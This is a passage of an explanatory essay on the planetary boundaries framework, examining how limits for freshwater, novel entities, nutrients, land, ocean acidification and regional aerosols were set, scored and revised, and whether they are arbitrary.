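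The baseline of 9.4% mostly follows from the percentile range chosen in step 2. If the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results count as deviations, about 10% of the land will deviate in a typical year, however stable or unstable the rivers are. A range from the 1st to the 99th percentile would have given a baseline of around 2%.

The boundary, 10.2%, is a level that streamflow deviations exceeded in about one in 20 preindustrial years. It resembles the reference range on a blood test, which often covers the middle 95% of healthy people. A result outside the range is unusual, but a doctor needs other evidence to know whether it is dangerous. The boundary likewise marks the point where the water cycle becomes unusual by preindustrial standards, and it is not based on any estimate of damage.

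Porkka and colleagues treat unusual water conditions as risky because plants, animals and farms have adapted to the amount and timing of water where they live, so more frequent extremes will probably hurt them. Soviet irrigation around the Aral Sea, for example, shrank the lake, wrecked its ecosystem and changed the local climate. This shows that large changes do harm in particular places, but not that harm to the whole planet starts at 10.2% of land area. Porkka and colleagues admit that the Earth system's responses may be too complex to quantify, and that people may learn only in retrospect where the danger began.

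The evidence that the water cycle has changed is much stronger than the evidence for where the limit should be. From 1996 to 2005, streamflow was outside its local range on an average of 18.2% of the land, almost twice the baseline share. When Porkka and colleagues used wider ranges, so that only more extreme months counted, the relative increase was larger.

In 2026, Virkki, Andersen and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer models and data up to 2019 in *Regionally divergent drivers behind transgressions of the freshwater change planetary boundary*. They put the baseline at 10.3%, the boundary at 12.9% and the latest reading at 22.6%. They estimated that the world passed the boundary around the 1940s, rather than in 1905, as in the earlier analysis. Part of the difference may come from their baseline, which holds land and water use at 1901 levels, when some people were already irrigating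 and building dams. They call the link between these deviations and risk to the Earth system "a general presumption", and say that collecting evidence to test it is a priority.

### Novel entities: a rule about testing

Neither of these methods works for synthetic chemicals, plastics and other novel entities. The 2024 review by Rockström and colleagues points out that these did not exist in the Holocene, so we can't learn from that period how much of them the planet tolerates. There is no past variability to measure and no record of the planet crossing a threshold.

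In 2009, Rockström and colleagues considered looking for a dangerous concentration of each chemical but gave up the idea. There were 80,000 to 100,000 chemicals on the market. Researchers had toxicity data for a few thousand of them and knew almost nothing about their combined effects.

In place of the missing number, Richardson and colleagues adopted the rule that no new substance should be released without adequate safety testing. The resulting limit of zero comes from the view that a new substance is unsafe until someone has shown otherwise. It matches the preindustrial value but doesn't depend on any study of preindustrial conditions.

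The best argument for the rule is that people have often discovered the harm too late. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed safe until they damaged the ozone layer, and the hole over Antarctica came as a surprise. A substance with no history may spread around the world before anyone sees signs of trouble, so the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release it.

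A limit of zero also lets researchers say that people are past the boundary without measuring how far, because even a rough figure for one part of the world is enough. Nobody knows the global percentage of untested chemicals, but Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of the chemicals on the European Union's register had been in use for at least ten years without a safety assessment.

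The variable has serious gaps as a measure of the planet's condition, though. If companies tested every chemical they already sell, the percentage would fall to zero even if the amount of pollution stayed the same. A chemical that failed its tests but stayed on the market would not count either, although Richardson and colleagues say that chemicals should be certified as harmless. Their definition of novel entities also covers nuclear waste and genetically modified organisms, which a percentage of chemicals leaves out. Someone also has to decide what "adequate" testing is. Most safety studies cover narrow kinds of toxicity, and few include effects on the Earth system.

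### How far past a boundary is the world?

Because the control variables have different units, comparing them requires a common scale. One way is to measure how far a reading has moved from the baseline, as a multiple of the distance that the boundary allows:

score = (current value − baseline) / (boundary − baseline)

A score of 0 means the variable is at its baseline, and 1 means it is at the boundary. In the 2023 revision, CO2 had a baseline of 280 ppm, a boundary of 350 ppm and a current value of 417 ppm, so its score was (417 − 280) / (350 − 280) = 137/70, or about 1.96. People had raised the CO2 concentration by almost twice as much as the boundary allows.

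Another way is to measure how far a reading has moved through the zone of increasing risk. On this scale the boundary is 0 and the high-risk line is 1, and a negative number means the reading is still on the safe side. The 2024 review by Rockström and colleagues uses a scale of this type for its diagrams. Calculated from the values that Richardson and colleagues give, the two scores are:

| Control variable | Baseline | Boundary | High-risk line | Reading in 2023 revision | Score from baseline (boundary = 1) | Position in risk zone (high-risk line = 1) |
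|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue water (% of land with disturbed streamflow) | 9.4 | 10.2 | 50 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 0.20 |
| Green water (% of land with disturbed soil moisture) | 9.8 | 11.1 | 50 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 0.12 |
| Nitrogen (million tonnes a year) | 0 | 62 | 82 | 190 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Radiative forcing (watts per square meter) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.91 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| CO2 (ppm) | 280 | 350 | 450 | 417 | 1.96 | 0.67 |
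| Forest (% of original cover) | 100 | 75 | 54 | 60 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Ozone (Dobson units) | 290 | 276 | 261 | 284.6 | 0.39 | −0.57 |
| Novel entities (% of chemicals untested) | 0 | 0 | None | Unknown | Undefined | Undefined |

Blue water has by far the highest score measured from the baseline, but it is barely into its risk zone. Its score of 11 comes from dividing a change of 8.8 percentage points by an allowed margin of only 0.8. If the boundary were 11% of land area instead of 10.2%, the score would halve to 5.5, even if river flows stayed the same. Blue water's low position in the risk zone is not much more reliable, because it depends on a high-risk line of 50% that the researchers call provisional. Novel entities have no score because their baseline and boundary are both zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

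This can be misleading, as with the 2026 freshwater numbers. They give a score of 12.3/2.6, or about 4.7, less than half the earlier 11, even though the share of land with disturbed streamflow had risen from 18.2% to 22.6%. The score fell because the allowed margin had more than tripled. A likely reason for the larger margin is the choice of weather data. In the earlier study, each climate model generated its own random weather, so combining the models evened out wet and dry years and made the preindustrial world look very steady. The later study used reconstructions of real weather with the warming trend removed, so its models had many of their dry years at the same time, which left more variation in the baseline.

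Researchers have found ways around the problem. Richardson and colleagues draw the boundary at the same distance from the center for every process in their diagram except freshwater. To compare river basins, Virkki and colleagues use the allowed margin only up to the boundary. Beyond it, they divide the overshoot by the boundary and add 1. Applied to the global streamflow figures, their formula gives about 1.8 for both the earlier and the later study. That is more stable than a drop from 11 to 4.7, but it doesn't show that the disturbed area grew. The scores are most useful for following one variable over time with the same baseline and boundary, and are a poor way to decide which process is in the worst condition.

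The two climate variables fall into different risk zones in the 2023 revision, as they do in the 2026 readings. On the second scale, CO2 is at 0.67 and radiative forcing is at 3.8. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues considered the two boundaries equivalent because cooling from airborne particles roughly canceled the warming from greenhouse gases other than CO2. They warned that this balance could change.

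But even if those effects canceled exactly, the high-risk lines for CO2 and forcing would not match. By a standard approximation, CO2 alone adds about 1.2 watts per square meter at 350 ppm, which is close to the forcing boundary of 1. At 450 ppm it adds about 2.5, far above the high-risk line of 1.5, which CO2 alone would reach at about 370 ppm. Forcing was already past that line in the 2009 paper, at 1.6 watts per square meter.

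### How much risk, and how much time to react?

A simple model can show what the choice in step 5 involves. It is only an illustration, and Rockström and colleagues did not calculate their boundaries this way. Suppose there is a single threshold for CO2, and that people need some time to stop the rise once they reach the boundary. Then:

boundary = (level with chance α of having passed the threshold) − (rate of rise × reaction time)

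Here α is the risk people are willing to take of crossing the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 350 to 450 ppm, each ppm above 350 adds one percentage point to the chance of having crossed it. With α at 10%, CO2 should peak at no more than 360 ppm. If CO2 rises by 2.5 ppm a year and people take 20 years to stop it, it will rise another 50 ppm after they start to act, so they would have to start by 310 ppm.

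| Accepted chance of crossing (α) | Highest acceptable CO2 level | Boundary with a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 350 ppm | 300 ppm |
| 1% | 351 ppm | 301 ppm |
| 10% | 360 ppm | 310 ppm |
| 33% | 383 ppm | 333 ppm |
| 50% | 400 ppm | 350 ppm |

Evidence can improve most of the inputs. Ice records may narrow the possible range for the threshold, and a different range gives a different answer. With the 2009 range of 350 to 550 ppm, for example, a 10% chance corresponds to 370 ppm instead of 360. Instruments measure the rate of rise, and past experience gives some indication of how fast governments and industries can change.

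No such evidence exists for α. Two people could agree on every fact about ice and CO2, yet one could accept a 1% chance of losing an ice sheet while the other accepts 33%. They would want limits 32 ppm apart, and neither would have made a scientific mistake. If they tried to settle the disagreement by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of losing the ice, they would still have to make value judgments about how much a flooded coastline is worth and how much weight to give to people who will live centuries from now.

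In the model, the same boundary can also reflect very different attitudes to risk. If people can stop the rise immediately, a limit of 350 ppm means accepting no chance of crossing the threshold. With a 20-year delay, it means accepting a 50% chance. A boundary at the safe end of the zone is therefore less cautious the more slowly people respond to it.

In practice, people have responded slowly. CO2 has risen by 76 ppm in the 39 years since it passed the boundary, and it is still rising. To keep CO2 below 360 ppm with a response that slow, people would have had to start responding at 284 ppm or lower, which is almost the preindustrial level.

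Large ice sheets take centuries or longer to melt, so CO2 might be able to exceed a threshold for a while and come back down before the loss becomes irreversible. In the box by Rockström and colleagues, a boundary's position also depends on how long people can stay past it before the system tips. Adding this delay to the model would raise the boundary, but nobody knows by how much, and people would have to decide whether to count on it.

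## Are the numbers arbitrary?

Critics have called the boundaries arbitrary since 2009, but they mean at least three different things by it:

- Most of the limits have no global threshold behind them, so nothing special happens at the number.
- Even where a threshold probably exists, the researchers chose where in the zone of risk to put the limit.
- The researchers also chose what to measure, and a different control variable could change the result.

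A boundary can be open to one of these charges and not another. The ocean's limit is one of the least reliable, even though the ocean has a real chemical threshold. Nitrogen has no known global threshold, but almost any reasonable limit for it would give the same result.

### Does a limit need a threshold?

In their 2012 review, Nordhaus and colleagues found good evidence of global thresholds only for climate change and ocean acidification. They considered the ozone threshold partial and the phosphorus threshold speculative. They found none for land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, freshwater, aerosols or chemical pollution, and called setting a boundary for these six "an arbitrary exercise". A stricter limit would allow less damage, but the damage would not suddenly get worse at any particular point.

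Brook and colleagues argued in 2013 that land ecosystems probably have no planetary tipping point. Ecosystems worldwide would tip together only if people disturbed every region in much the same way and ecosystems responded alike, or if changes spread easily between continents. Neither seems to be true, so Brook and colleagues expected fairly smooth change at the global scale.

The harshest criticism came from three ecologists, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (online 2017, print 2018). They objected to using the extinction rate as a control variable. When Polynesians reached Hawaii about 1,500 years ago, they wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate for those decades would have looked exceptional, but no global collapse followed. Montoya and colleagues also asked why the speed of loss should matter more than the total number of species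 lost.

Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied within weeks, in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*. They said they had never claimed a planetary tipping point for biodiversity, and quoted their 2015 revision, in which a boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". They assume that most of the nine processes have no such threshold, and they consider it "immaterial" to the framework whether biodiversity has one.

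Montoya and colleagues had anticipated this answer. Their article quoted the 2015 acknowledgment that some processes lack a single global threshold, and commented that it "admits their arbitrary nature". They argued that if gradual change counts as well as sudden change, researchers could put the limit anywhere.

The reply is right that Rockström and colleagues defined boundaries as distinct from thresholds from the start. Montoya and colleagues were wrong to write that the framework treats the extinction rate as past a tipping point. The misreading is understandable, because the abstract of the 2009 paper warns that crossing a boundary could be catastrophic due to the risk of crossing thresholds. Much of the framework's urgency came from that risk, although most of its processes are not known to have thresholds.

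The two sides also disagreed about smaller scales. Montoya and colleagues wrote that neither theory nor data support any level of biodiversity below which ecosystems stop working properly. The reply called this contrary to the evidence, because lakes and reefs can flip between stable states. Both could be correct, since a lake that turns murky after too much fertilizer has crossed a threshold for nutrients, which is different from a threshold for the number of species.

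The two sides mostly agree that global thresholds are rare, but disagree about what follows. The lack of a threshold doesn't seem enough to make a boundary arbitrary. For example, the risk of a car crash rises gradually with the alcohol in a driver's blood, and countries set different legal limits. Each limit is a convention, because a slightly different one would have been just as defensible, but researchers know roughly how the risk rises, so not just any number would do. A planetary boundary without a threshold needs similar evidence of how harm grows as the control variable changes. The amount of evidence varies a lot between boundaries.

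### How have the limits changed?

The revisions since 2009 are a good test of whether the numbers are arbitrary, because they include cases where the limit moved, where the variable changed, and where neither did. The table gives the limits from Rockström and colleagues (2009), Richardson and colleagues (2023) and Sakschewski and colleagues (2025), with the readings in brackets.

| Process and unit | 2009 | 2023 | 2025 |
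|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 (ppm) | 350 (387) | 350 (417) | 350 (423) |
| Extinctions (per million species a year) | 10 (at least 100) | 10 (over 100) | 10 (100 to 1,000) |
| Human take of plant growth | Not used | 10% (30%) | 10% (30%) |
| Nitrogen (million tonnes a year) | 35 (about 120) | 62 (190) | 62 (165) |
| Phosphorus reaching the sea (million tonnes a year) | About 10 (about 9) | 11 (22.6) | Not listed |
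| Phosphorus in fertilizer (million tonnes a year) | Not used | 6.2 (17.5) | 6.2 (18.2) |
| Land | At most 15% cropland (12%) | At least 75% of forest left (60%) | At least 75% of forest left (59%) |
| Freshwater | 4,000 km³ used a year (2,600) | 10.2% of land disturbed (18.2%) | 12.9% of land disturbed (22.6%) |
| Ocean (aragonite saturation) | At least 2.75 (2.9) | At least 2.75 (2.8) | At least 2.86 (2.84) |

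The CO2 limit has stayed at 350 ppm throughout, which alone proves little because researchers can be reluctant to change a famous number. But Richardson and colleagues give a reason for keeping it that doesn't depend on the ancient ice record. They cite later studies in which the risk of extreme effects increases markedly above 1°C of warming, roughly the amount associated with 350 ppm. This supports a limit near 350 ppm, though not that exact figure.

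### Nitrogen and phosphorus

People turn nitrogen from the air into forms that plants can use, mostly to make fertilizer. In 2009 they were converting about 150 million tonnes a year, 120 million of it through industry and crops such as beans. Rockström and colleagues proposed a limit of 35 million tonnes and called it a "first guess only".

They described that guess in two ways. In the text, 35 million tonnes is about a quarter of the nitrogen people were then converting, and in the table it is about a quarter of what land ecosystems convert naturally. Both descriptions fit because the human and natural totals were similar. Neither explains why the share should be a quarter rather than a third or a half.

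The 2015 revision raised the nitrogen limit to 62 million tonnes, using work that de Vries and colleagues had published in 2013. They estimated how much nitrogen could run off into rivers and lakes before it harmed them, then worked back to the amount people could safely add. The result still depends on which standard of water quality they use, but unlike the first guess, it is based on an estimate of harm.

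The nitrogen limit nearly doubled, and the amount people add still exceeded it. The 2025 reading is also twice the high-risk line. Even if the limit were 50% higher, people would be adding too much. The choice of variable is less settled. Sakschewski and colleagues propose measuring the surplus nitrogen that farms leave in the environment, and including nitrogen from burning fossil fuels, which the current variable leaves out.

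The phosphorus limit looks stranger because it is far above the level that may have been dangerous in the past. Phosphorus feeds algae in the sea, which use up oxygen when they die and rot. The 20% rise in phosphorus that may have triggered the ancient oxygen losses amounts to only about 225,000 tonnes a year. People were already adding about 9 million tonnes a year, and Rockström and colleagues set the limit at about 10 million.

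They explain that the ocean responds very slowly. It holds so much phosphorus that even the greatly increased inflow would take about 10,000 years to double the amount. The 20% figure applies to an increase that lasts long enough for the whole ocean to adjust. In a tentative model run, they kept the inflow at ten times its natural level for 1,000 years, and the share of the ocean without oxygen rose from 14% to 22%. It kept rising for another 1,000 years after the inflow returned to normal, but the ocean never lost all its oxygen. They also estimated that the world's phosphate rock could not sustain this inflow for more than 1,000 years.

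This is a coherent reason to allow more than 20%, but it doesn't explain why the limit is ten times the natural flow rather than five or twenty. The researchers described both the limit and its upper range of 100 times the natural flow as tentative. The limit was also only slightly above the level people had already reached.

A bigger problem is that the limit was set to prevent only a remote catastrophe. Rockström and colleagues expected the same inflow to cause widespread oxygen loss in some coastal seas, which the limit would not have prevented. The biogeochemist William Schlesinger objected in 2009 that managing by thresholds lets slow, diffuse damage continue until the limit is near, and this objection applies to phosphorus more than to any other boundary. The 2015 revision partly addressed it by adding a stricter limit on phosphorus in fertilizer to protect lakes and rivers.

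The reported flow of phosphorus into the sea was just inside its limit in 2009 and double the limit in 2015. By then the researchers had replaced an estimate of about 9 million tonnes for the year 2000 with a newer one of about 22 million. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies counted. Richardson and colleagues found no later study of this flow, so they used the newer estimate again in 2023.

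### Land and freshwater: a new variable, a new status

In 2009, farmers grew crops on about 12% of the world's ice-free land. Rockström and colleagues proposed a limit of 15% but gave no calculation that leads to that figure. They wrote of an "allowed" expansion of about 400 million hectares, an area larger than India, and expected farmers to use it up over the coming decades. They wanted the new fields to be on land such as abandoned farms and savannas, not in forests.

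The 2015 revision replaced cropland with the share of original forest still standing, because forests are more strongly linked to the climate than any other type of vegetation. At least 75% should remain, and by 2023 only 60% did. The change of variable was enough to move land use from comfortably within its limit to well past it. The forest variable reflects forest cleared for cattle, which the cropland variable missed, but not prairie plowed for crops.

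The advice changed along with the variable. In 2009, the framework allowed farmland to expand by 400 million hectares. In their 2017 reply to Montoya and colleagues, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen wrote that the boundaries imply almost no further expansion.

Freshwater is an even clearer case, because Richardson and colleagues give figures for both variables in the same paper. The original variable was the amount of water that people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers and don't return. A recent estimate put this at about 1,700 cubic kilometers a year, or 43% of the 4,000 limit. The new variable is the share of land where streamflow is outside its preindustrial range, and it was at 178% of its limit. With the old variable, they would have counted five transgressed boundaries in 2023 instead of six. If the framework had used the new one from the start, freshwater would have been over its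 limit in 2009.

There were good reasons to switch, because the old variable, water use, missed dried-out soils, places that had become too wet, and changes in the timing of river flow. A dam that holds back the spring flood and releases it in summer uses up little water but can transform the river downstream. Rockström and colleagues had said in 2009 that water use was only a stand-in for a much more complicated process.

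The new variable covers more change, but it has no link to harm comparable to the old limit's. The old limit was loosely connected to physical water scarcity, which researchers expected once people withdrew 5,000 to 6,000 cubic kilometers a year. Sakschewski and colleagues identify climate change as the main driver of the disturbance, so the freshwater boundary now partly measures the same problem as the climate boundary.

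### The living world

The researchers have had the most trouble finding a variable for the living world. In 2009 they used the extinction rate as an "interim indicator", because they thought science could not yet measure how living things help regulate the planet. Fossils suggest a natural rate of 0.1 to 1 extinctions per million species a year. The researchers set the limit at 10, which they described as within an order of magnitude of the natural rate.

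In 2015 they added an index that compares how abundant species are with how abundant they would be in undisturbed habitat, and set its limit at 90%. Montoya and colleagues called the limits of both variables arbitrary and doubted that anyone could collect the necessary data. Richardson and colleagues dropped the index in 2023, partly because its link to how the planet works remained poorly understood, which is close to what the critics had said.

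Its replacement is the amount of plant growth that people take, as a percentage of average Holocene plant growth. This is easier to calculate and has a clear rationale, since other species can't use what people take. The argument for where to set the limit is weaker. Richardson and colleagues point out that many indicators of the state of nature are getting worse while people take 30%, and infer that 30% is far too much. They provisionally set the limit at 10% and the high-risk line at 20%. The declines are good evidence for a limit below 30%, but they fit a limit of 5% or 15% as well as they fit 10%.

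### Did the ocean change, or the baseline?

Seawater starts to dissolve unprotected aragonite shells when its aragonite saturation falls below 1. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary well above this threshold, at 80% of the preindustrial global average, to keep polar waters above 1 and give most corals adequate conditions. They called the result a "subjective value", and Eco-Business' *The latest science on ocean acidification* reports that some researchers thought a 20% drop was too much to allow.

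In 2023, Richardson and colleagues put the average at 2.8, just above the limit of 2.75. Two years later, Sakschewski and colleagues reported that the ocean had crossed its boundary, although their reading of 2.84 was slightly better than the earlier one. The limit, set at 80% of the preindustrial value, had risen to 2.86 because newer model simulations put that value at 3.57 instead of 3.44.

Findlay, Feely and colleagues (2025), in *Ocean Acidification*, made their own estimate of the present value and got 2.90. The table compares all three readings with both limits:

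| Reading | Old limit of 2.75 (baseline 3.44) | New limit of 2.86 (baseline 3.57) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.80 (Richardson and colleagues) | Safe | Crossed |
| 2.84 (Sakschewski and colleagues) | Safe | Crossed |
| 2.90 (Findlay and colleagues) | Safe | Safe |

None of these readings crosses the old limit, so the revised baseline explains the whole change of status between 2023 and 2025. But the revision moved the limit by only about 0.1, while saturation has fallen by about 0.73 since 1750. Saturation has been falling by roughly 0.1 a decade. At that rate, it would drop from 2.84 in 2024 to the old limit in the early 2030s, so the revision brought the announcement forward by about ten years.

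The new baseline is also defensible. Findlay and colleagues point out that 3.44 matches the simulated ocean of 1850, while 3.57 matches that of 1750. CO2 rose from about 278 to 286 ppm between those dates. The climate boundary starts from 280 ppm, so 1750 is the more consistent choice.

The breach is less certain than announced. When Findlay and colleagues allowed for both dates and for errors in the data, they found that average saturation had fallen by 17.3%, give or take 5 percentage points. That is less than 20%, but 20% is within the range of uncertainty. Sakschewski and colleagues cite this study as independent support for the breach, but it is weaker support than they imply. Its clearest evidence is regional. About 40% of the ocean's surface had passed the 20% mark by 2020.

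The 2026 reading of 2.85 is only 0.01 below the limit, much less than the limit's uncertainty, which Findlay and colleagues put at about 0.05. The European Space Agency's page *Ocean Acidification in the Planetary Boundaries Framework* describes new data sets that researchers supplied for the 2026 assessment. The rise from 2.84 is more likely to come from the new data than from any recovery.

Findlay and colleagues also checked whether a 20% limit achieves what its designers wanted. They estimated how far average saturation could fall before conditions became marginal for different animals:

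| What the limit would protect | Largest fall from the preindustrial average in its habitat |
|---|---|
| Polar sea snails, from mild shell damage | 13% |
| Warm-water corals, from marginal conditions | 15% (global average) |
| Polar sea snails, from severe shell damage | 31% |
| Oysters and mussels on coasts, from marginal conditions | 51% |

These estimates are rough, and the first has an error of 16 percentage points, but they show how much the limit depends on which animals people want to protect and how much harm to those animals they will accept. Findlay and colleagues recommend allowing a fall of only 10%, a limit the surface ocean had passed by 2000.

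In *Revisiting the ocean acidification planetary boundary*, Findlay and Feely (2026) conclude that the 20% limit meets neither of its original aims. The aim for polar waters may never have been fully achievable, since models suggest that about 5% of the Arctic's surface was below the threshold before industrialization. They call the single value "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest a limit based on natural variation instead.

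They also report a debate over which control variable to use. Many biologists prefer acidity because it affects more kinds of animals than aragonite saturation does. Acidity also leaves chemical traces that let scientists reconstruct its past levels, whereas aragonite saturation has no widely accepted equivalent. Mathesius and Caesar, at the Potsdam institute, are reviewing the earlier assumptions and considering other indicators (*Ocean Acidification in the Planetary Boundaries Framework*, 2026), so the ocean limit may well change again.

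### Which charges hold?

The three charges apply to the boundaries very unevenly:

| Boundary | No known global threshold | Weak evidence for the exact limit | Variable or baseline has changed the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | No, ice sheets probably have thresholds | Partly, evidence supports a range | No |
| Ocean acidification | No, there is a chemical threshold | Yes | Yes, the baseline |
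| Ozone depletion | Yes, outside the polar regions | Yes | No |
| Nitrogen | Yes | Partly, better since 2015 | No |
| Phosphorus | Partly, one may exist but is remote | Yes | Yes, through a new estimate of the flow |
| Land | Yes | Yes | Yes, the variable |
| Freshwater | Yes | Yes | Yes, the variable |
| Biosphere integrity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aerosols | Yes | Yes | First global limit in 2023 |
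| Novel entities | Yes | The limit is a rule about testing | First limit in 2023 |

How much a boundary's exact position matters depends on how far past it the measured value is. Sangomla lists land, freshwater and ocean acidification in the zone of increasing risk in 2026. If the researchers had set every boundary at the high-risk line instead of the safe end of that zone, these three would count as safe, and the number of boundaries crossed would fall from seven to four. Climate change, biosphere integrity and nutrient flows would still count as crossed because they are past the high-risk line too, as would novel entities, though only by expert judgment. The count of seven out of nine therefore depends partly on a cautious convention, but the finding that people have gone much too far with nitrogen does not.

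### Can a conventional limit still be useful?

Montoya and colleagues think such limits do harm. If people believe there is a safe space, they may feel free to use all of it, and if the planet isn't visibly collapsing, they may conclude that they can go on depleting it. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen find this absurd. They point out that the critics praise international conservation targets, such as protecting 17% of the land and 10% of the ocean, and that governments could just as easily relax after meeting those targets.

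The reply is reasonable, because 17% doesn't mark a threshold in nature either. The critics have a better argument, though it concerns measurement rather than the lack of a threshold. Officials can check whether they have protected 17% of the land, but nobody can measure the global extinction rate with much confidence.

The worry that people will treat a limit as permission also has some basis. Rockström and colleagues did so themselves in 2009, when they wrote of an allowed expansion of farmland and called the gap between water use and its limit "room for maneuvering". There is less evidence that the framework has caused harm. Montoya and colleagues cite European forests, where advice to plant hardier trees and thin old stands threatened species that depend on old growth. But that advice came from policies to make forests more resilient and avoid local tipping points, so it is only indirect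 evidence against planetary limits.

Ozone shows that governments can manage a global process by acting on good evidence of harm, without knowing of a global threshold. The ozone hole over Antarctica was a real tipping point, but Rockström and colleagues found no clear one for the rest of the ozone layer, where they set the boundary at a 5% loss. Countries had already agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the gases responsible. Since the treaty came 22 years before the boundary, it can't show that the boundary helped.

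A conventional limit is most useful where more of something clearly does more harm and the reading is far past any plausible limit, as with nitrogen and extinctions. It is much less useful when the reading is close to the limit. We can learn almost nothing about whether the ocean is safe from a reading 0.01 below its limit, and a reading just inside a limit is a poor reason to clear another 400 million hectares.

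## Can one limit for the whole planet guide regions that differ?

The harm from clearing a hectare of forest or spreading a tonne of fertilizer depends heavily on where people do it. A single limit for the planet makes sense for CO2, though, because winds mix the gas through the whole atmosphere, and a tonne emitted in Lagos raises the global concentration as much as a tonne emitted in London. The long-lived gases that destroy ozone also spread worldwide, but they do most of their damage over Antarctica, where ozone has fallen to about 200 Dobson units in the southern spring, below the boundary of 276.

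For water, nutrients and land, the global figures add up changes in separate places. A full river in Canada does not help farmers beside an empty one in Central Asia. Nordhaus and colleagues objected in 2012 that a global limit is a poor guide to managing processes like these because they operate locally and regionally.

A global total can look safe while whole regions are in trouble. People worldwide were using less than half the water that the original freshwater limit allowed, even though irrigation had already drained most of the Aral Sea.

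The world can also exceed its limit for nitrogen while some regions need more of it. People add far more nitrogen than the limit allows, but farmers in much of Africa work poor soils with very little fertilizer. If every farmer cut back by the same percentage, African harvests would shrink and pollution there would barely change, because most of the excess comes from a few regions that use far more than their crops can absorb.

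The 2015 revision of the framework suggested that moving phosphorus from overloaded fields to poor soils could both raise world harvests and reduce the overshoot. It added that the safe totals for nitrogen and phosphorus might be higher if farmers distributed the two nutrients better. The nitrogen limit of 62 million tonnes therefore depends partly on where farmers now use fertilizer.

### Limits on two levels

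The main reply to the objection also came in 2015, when the researchers gave several processes regional limits alongside the global one. For rivers, they set the limit on safe withdrawals at 25% of the month's average flow in low-flow months and 55% in high-flow months. The 2023 revision dropped this rule. Its new variable for disturbed streamflow compares each place with its own past, but the boundary applies only to the global total.

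Forests have the most complete set of regional limits. The global boundary, 75% of original cover, is a weighted average of 85% for tropical forests, 85% for the boreal forests of the far north and 50% for temperate forests. The table uses the values that Richardson and colleagues gave in 2023:

| Forest | Cover left | Boundary | High-risk line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical, Americas | 83.9% | 85% | 60% | Increasing risk |
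| Tropical, Africa | 54.3% | 85% | 60% | High risk |
| Tropical, Asia | 37.5% | 85% | 60% | High risk |
| Temperate, Americas | 51.2% | 50% | 30% | Within boundary |
| Temperate, Europe | 34.2% | 50% | 30% | Increasing risk |
| Temperate, Asia | 37.9% | 50% | 30% | Increasing risk |
| Boreal, Americas | 56.6% | 85% | 60% | High risk |
| Boreal, Eurasia | 70.3% | 85% | 60% | Increasing risk |
| World | 60% | 75% | 54% | Increasing risk |

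The global figure puts forests in the zone of increasing risk, but only four of the eight regions are in that zone. Three are past their high-risk lines and one is within its boundary. A global average lets forest in the Amazon offset losses in Borneo, although the framework doesn't let a good result on one boundary offset a bad result on another. Regional limits prevent offsetting between regions.

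Some of the other regional limits are weaker. The "regional" limit for phosphorus, 6.2 million tonnes of fertilizer a year, is a total for all the world's cropland. Richardson and colleagues note that it is a global average and that the effects depend critically on how the fertilizer is distributed among regions. Farmers could meet the limit and still ruin every lake in one heavily farmed region.

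The regional limits are also meant mainly to protect the planet, not the region. The limit for temperate forests is lower, at 50% of the forest kept, because clearing them affects the global climate less than clearing tropical or boreal forests does. People in Europe may want to keep far more than half of their forests for wildlife, flood protection or timber, but the 50% figure doesn't take those uses into account. The 2015 revision presented its limits as an addition to local environmental rules, not a replacement for them. That division is reasonable, but a region within its planetary limits can still be in poor condition.

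### Haze over South Asia

Aerosols can be within the global boundary and still exceed a regional limit. The global measure is the difference in haze (optical depth) between the northern and southern hemispheres. A large difference cools one hemisphere more than the other and shifts the tropical rains. In 2026 the difference is 0.06, within the boundary of 0.1. But Globaïa puts the haze over South Asia at 0.32, above a regional limit of 0.25.

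The global variable could not have shown this, because it is the difference in haze between the two hemispheres. If the air in both became hazier by the same amount, the difference would not change.

The regional limit was first set by expert judgment. The 2015 revision used 0.15 as the background level over South Asia and estimated that the monsoon would probably weaken significantly at around 0.50. It set the limit at 0.25, which allows people to add 0.1 to the background.

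A decade later, Neethu, Tharammal and Bala (2025), in *A model-based assessment of the regional safe aerosol boundary*, tested that judgment with a climate model. They raised the average haze over South Asia from 0.14, the model's present-day value, to 0.25 and then to 0.50. Summer monsoon rain over India fell by just over 10% at 0.25 and about 19% at 0.50. The particles quickly suppressed clouds by blocking sunlight and making the air more stable. More slowly, they cooled the northern Indian Ocean relative to the western Pacific, which changed the winds so that air sank over South Asia. Rainfall decreased whether the particles mostly reflected or mostly absorbed sunlight.

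The Earth Commission, an international group of scientists that also proposes planetary limits, presents this as confirmation of the 0.25 limit in its January announcement, *Aerosol boundary confirmed* (2026). The study does link the limit to a definite harm, a link the freshwater boundary lacks. India's weather service counts a year with 10% less monsoon rain as a drought year, according to IISc Kernel's *Influence of Aerosols on Indian Summer Monsoon* (2025).

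But if haze of 0.25 is enough to make drought the average condition, the limit has no safety margin. The result could equally support a lower limit.

The study's starting point of 0.14 may also be too low. The Earth Commission describes it as today's level, but Richardson and colleagues reported 0.3 to 0.35 for South Asia. The study's abstract calls 0.14 a "modeled" value, and it is close to what the 2015 revision considered the background, so the model may contain much less haze than the real region does. If so, South Asia may already have lost some of the rain that the study treats as a future loss. Neethu and colleagues used only one model, and they recommend repeating the work with other models and for other monsoon regions. Testing other regions matters because Richardson and colleagues put haze over eastern China at 0.4 but did not know whether a limit designed for South Asia applies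 there.

South Asian governments cannot fully control the effect of haze on their rain, either. Air Quality News' *Monsoons in South Asia affected by improved air quality* describes simulations, led by Ankit Bhandekar of the University of Reading, which suggest that cleaner air across Asia would probably strengthen the monsoon. The size and even the direction of the change depended on which country cleaned its air. A regional limit can therefore show who is at risk without showing whose emissions have to change.

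### The Amazon and limits that move

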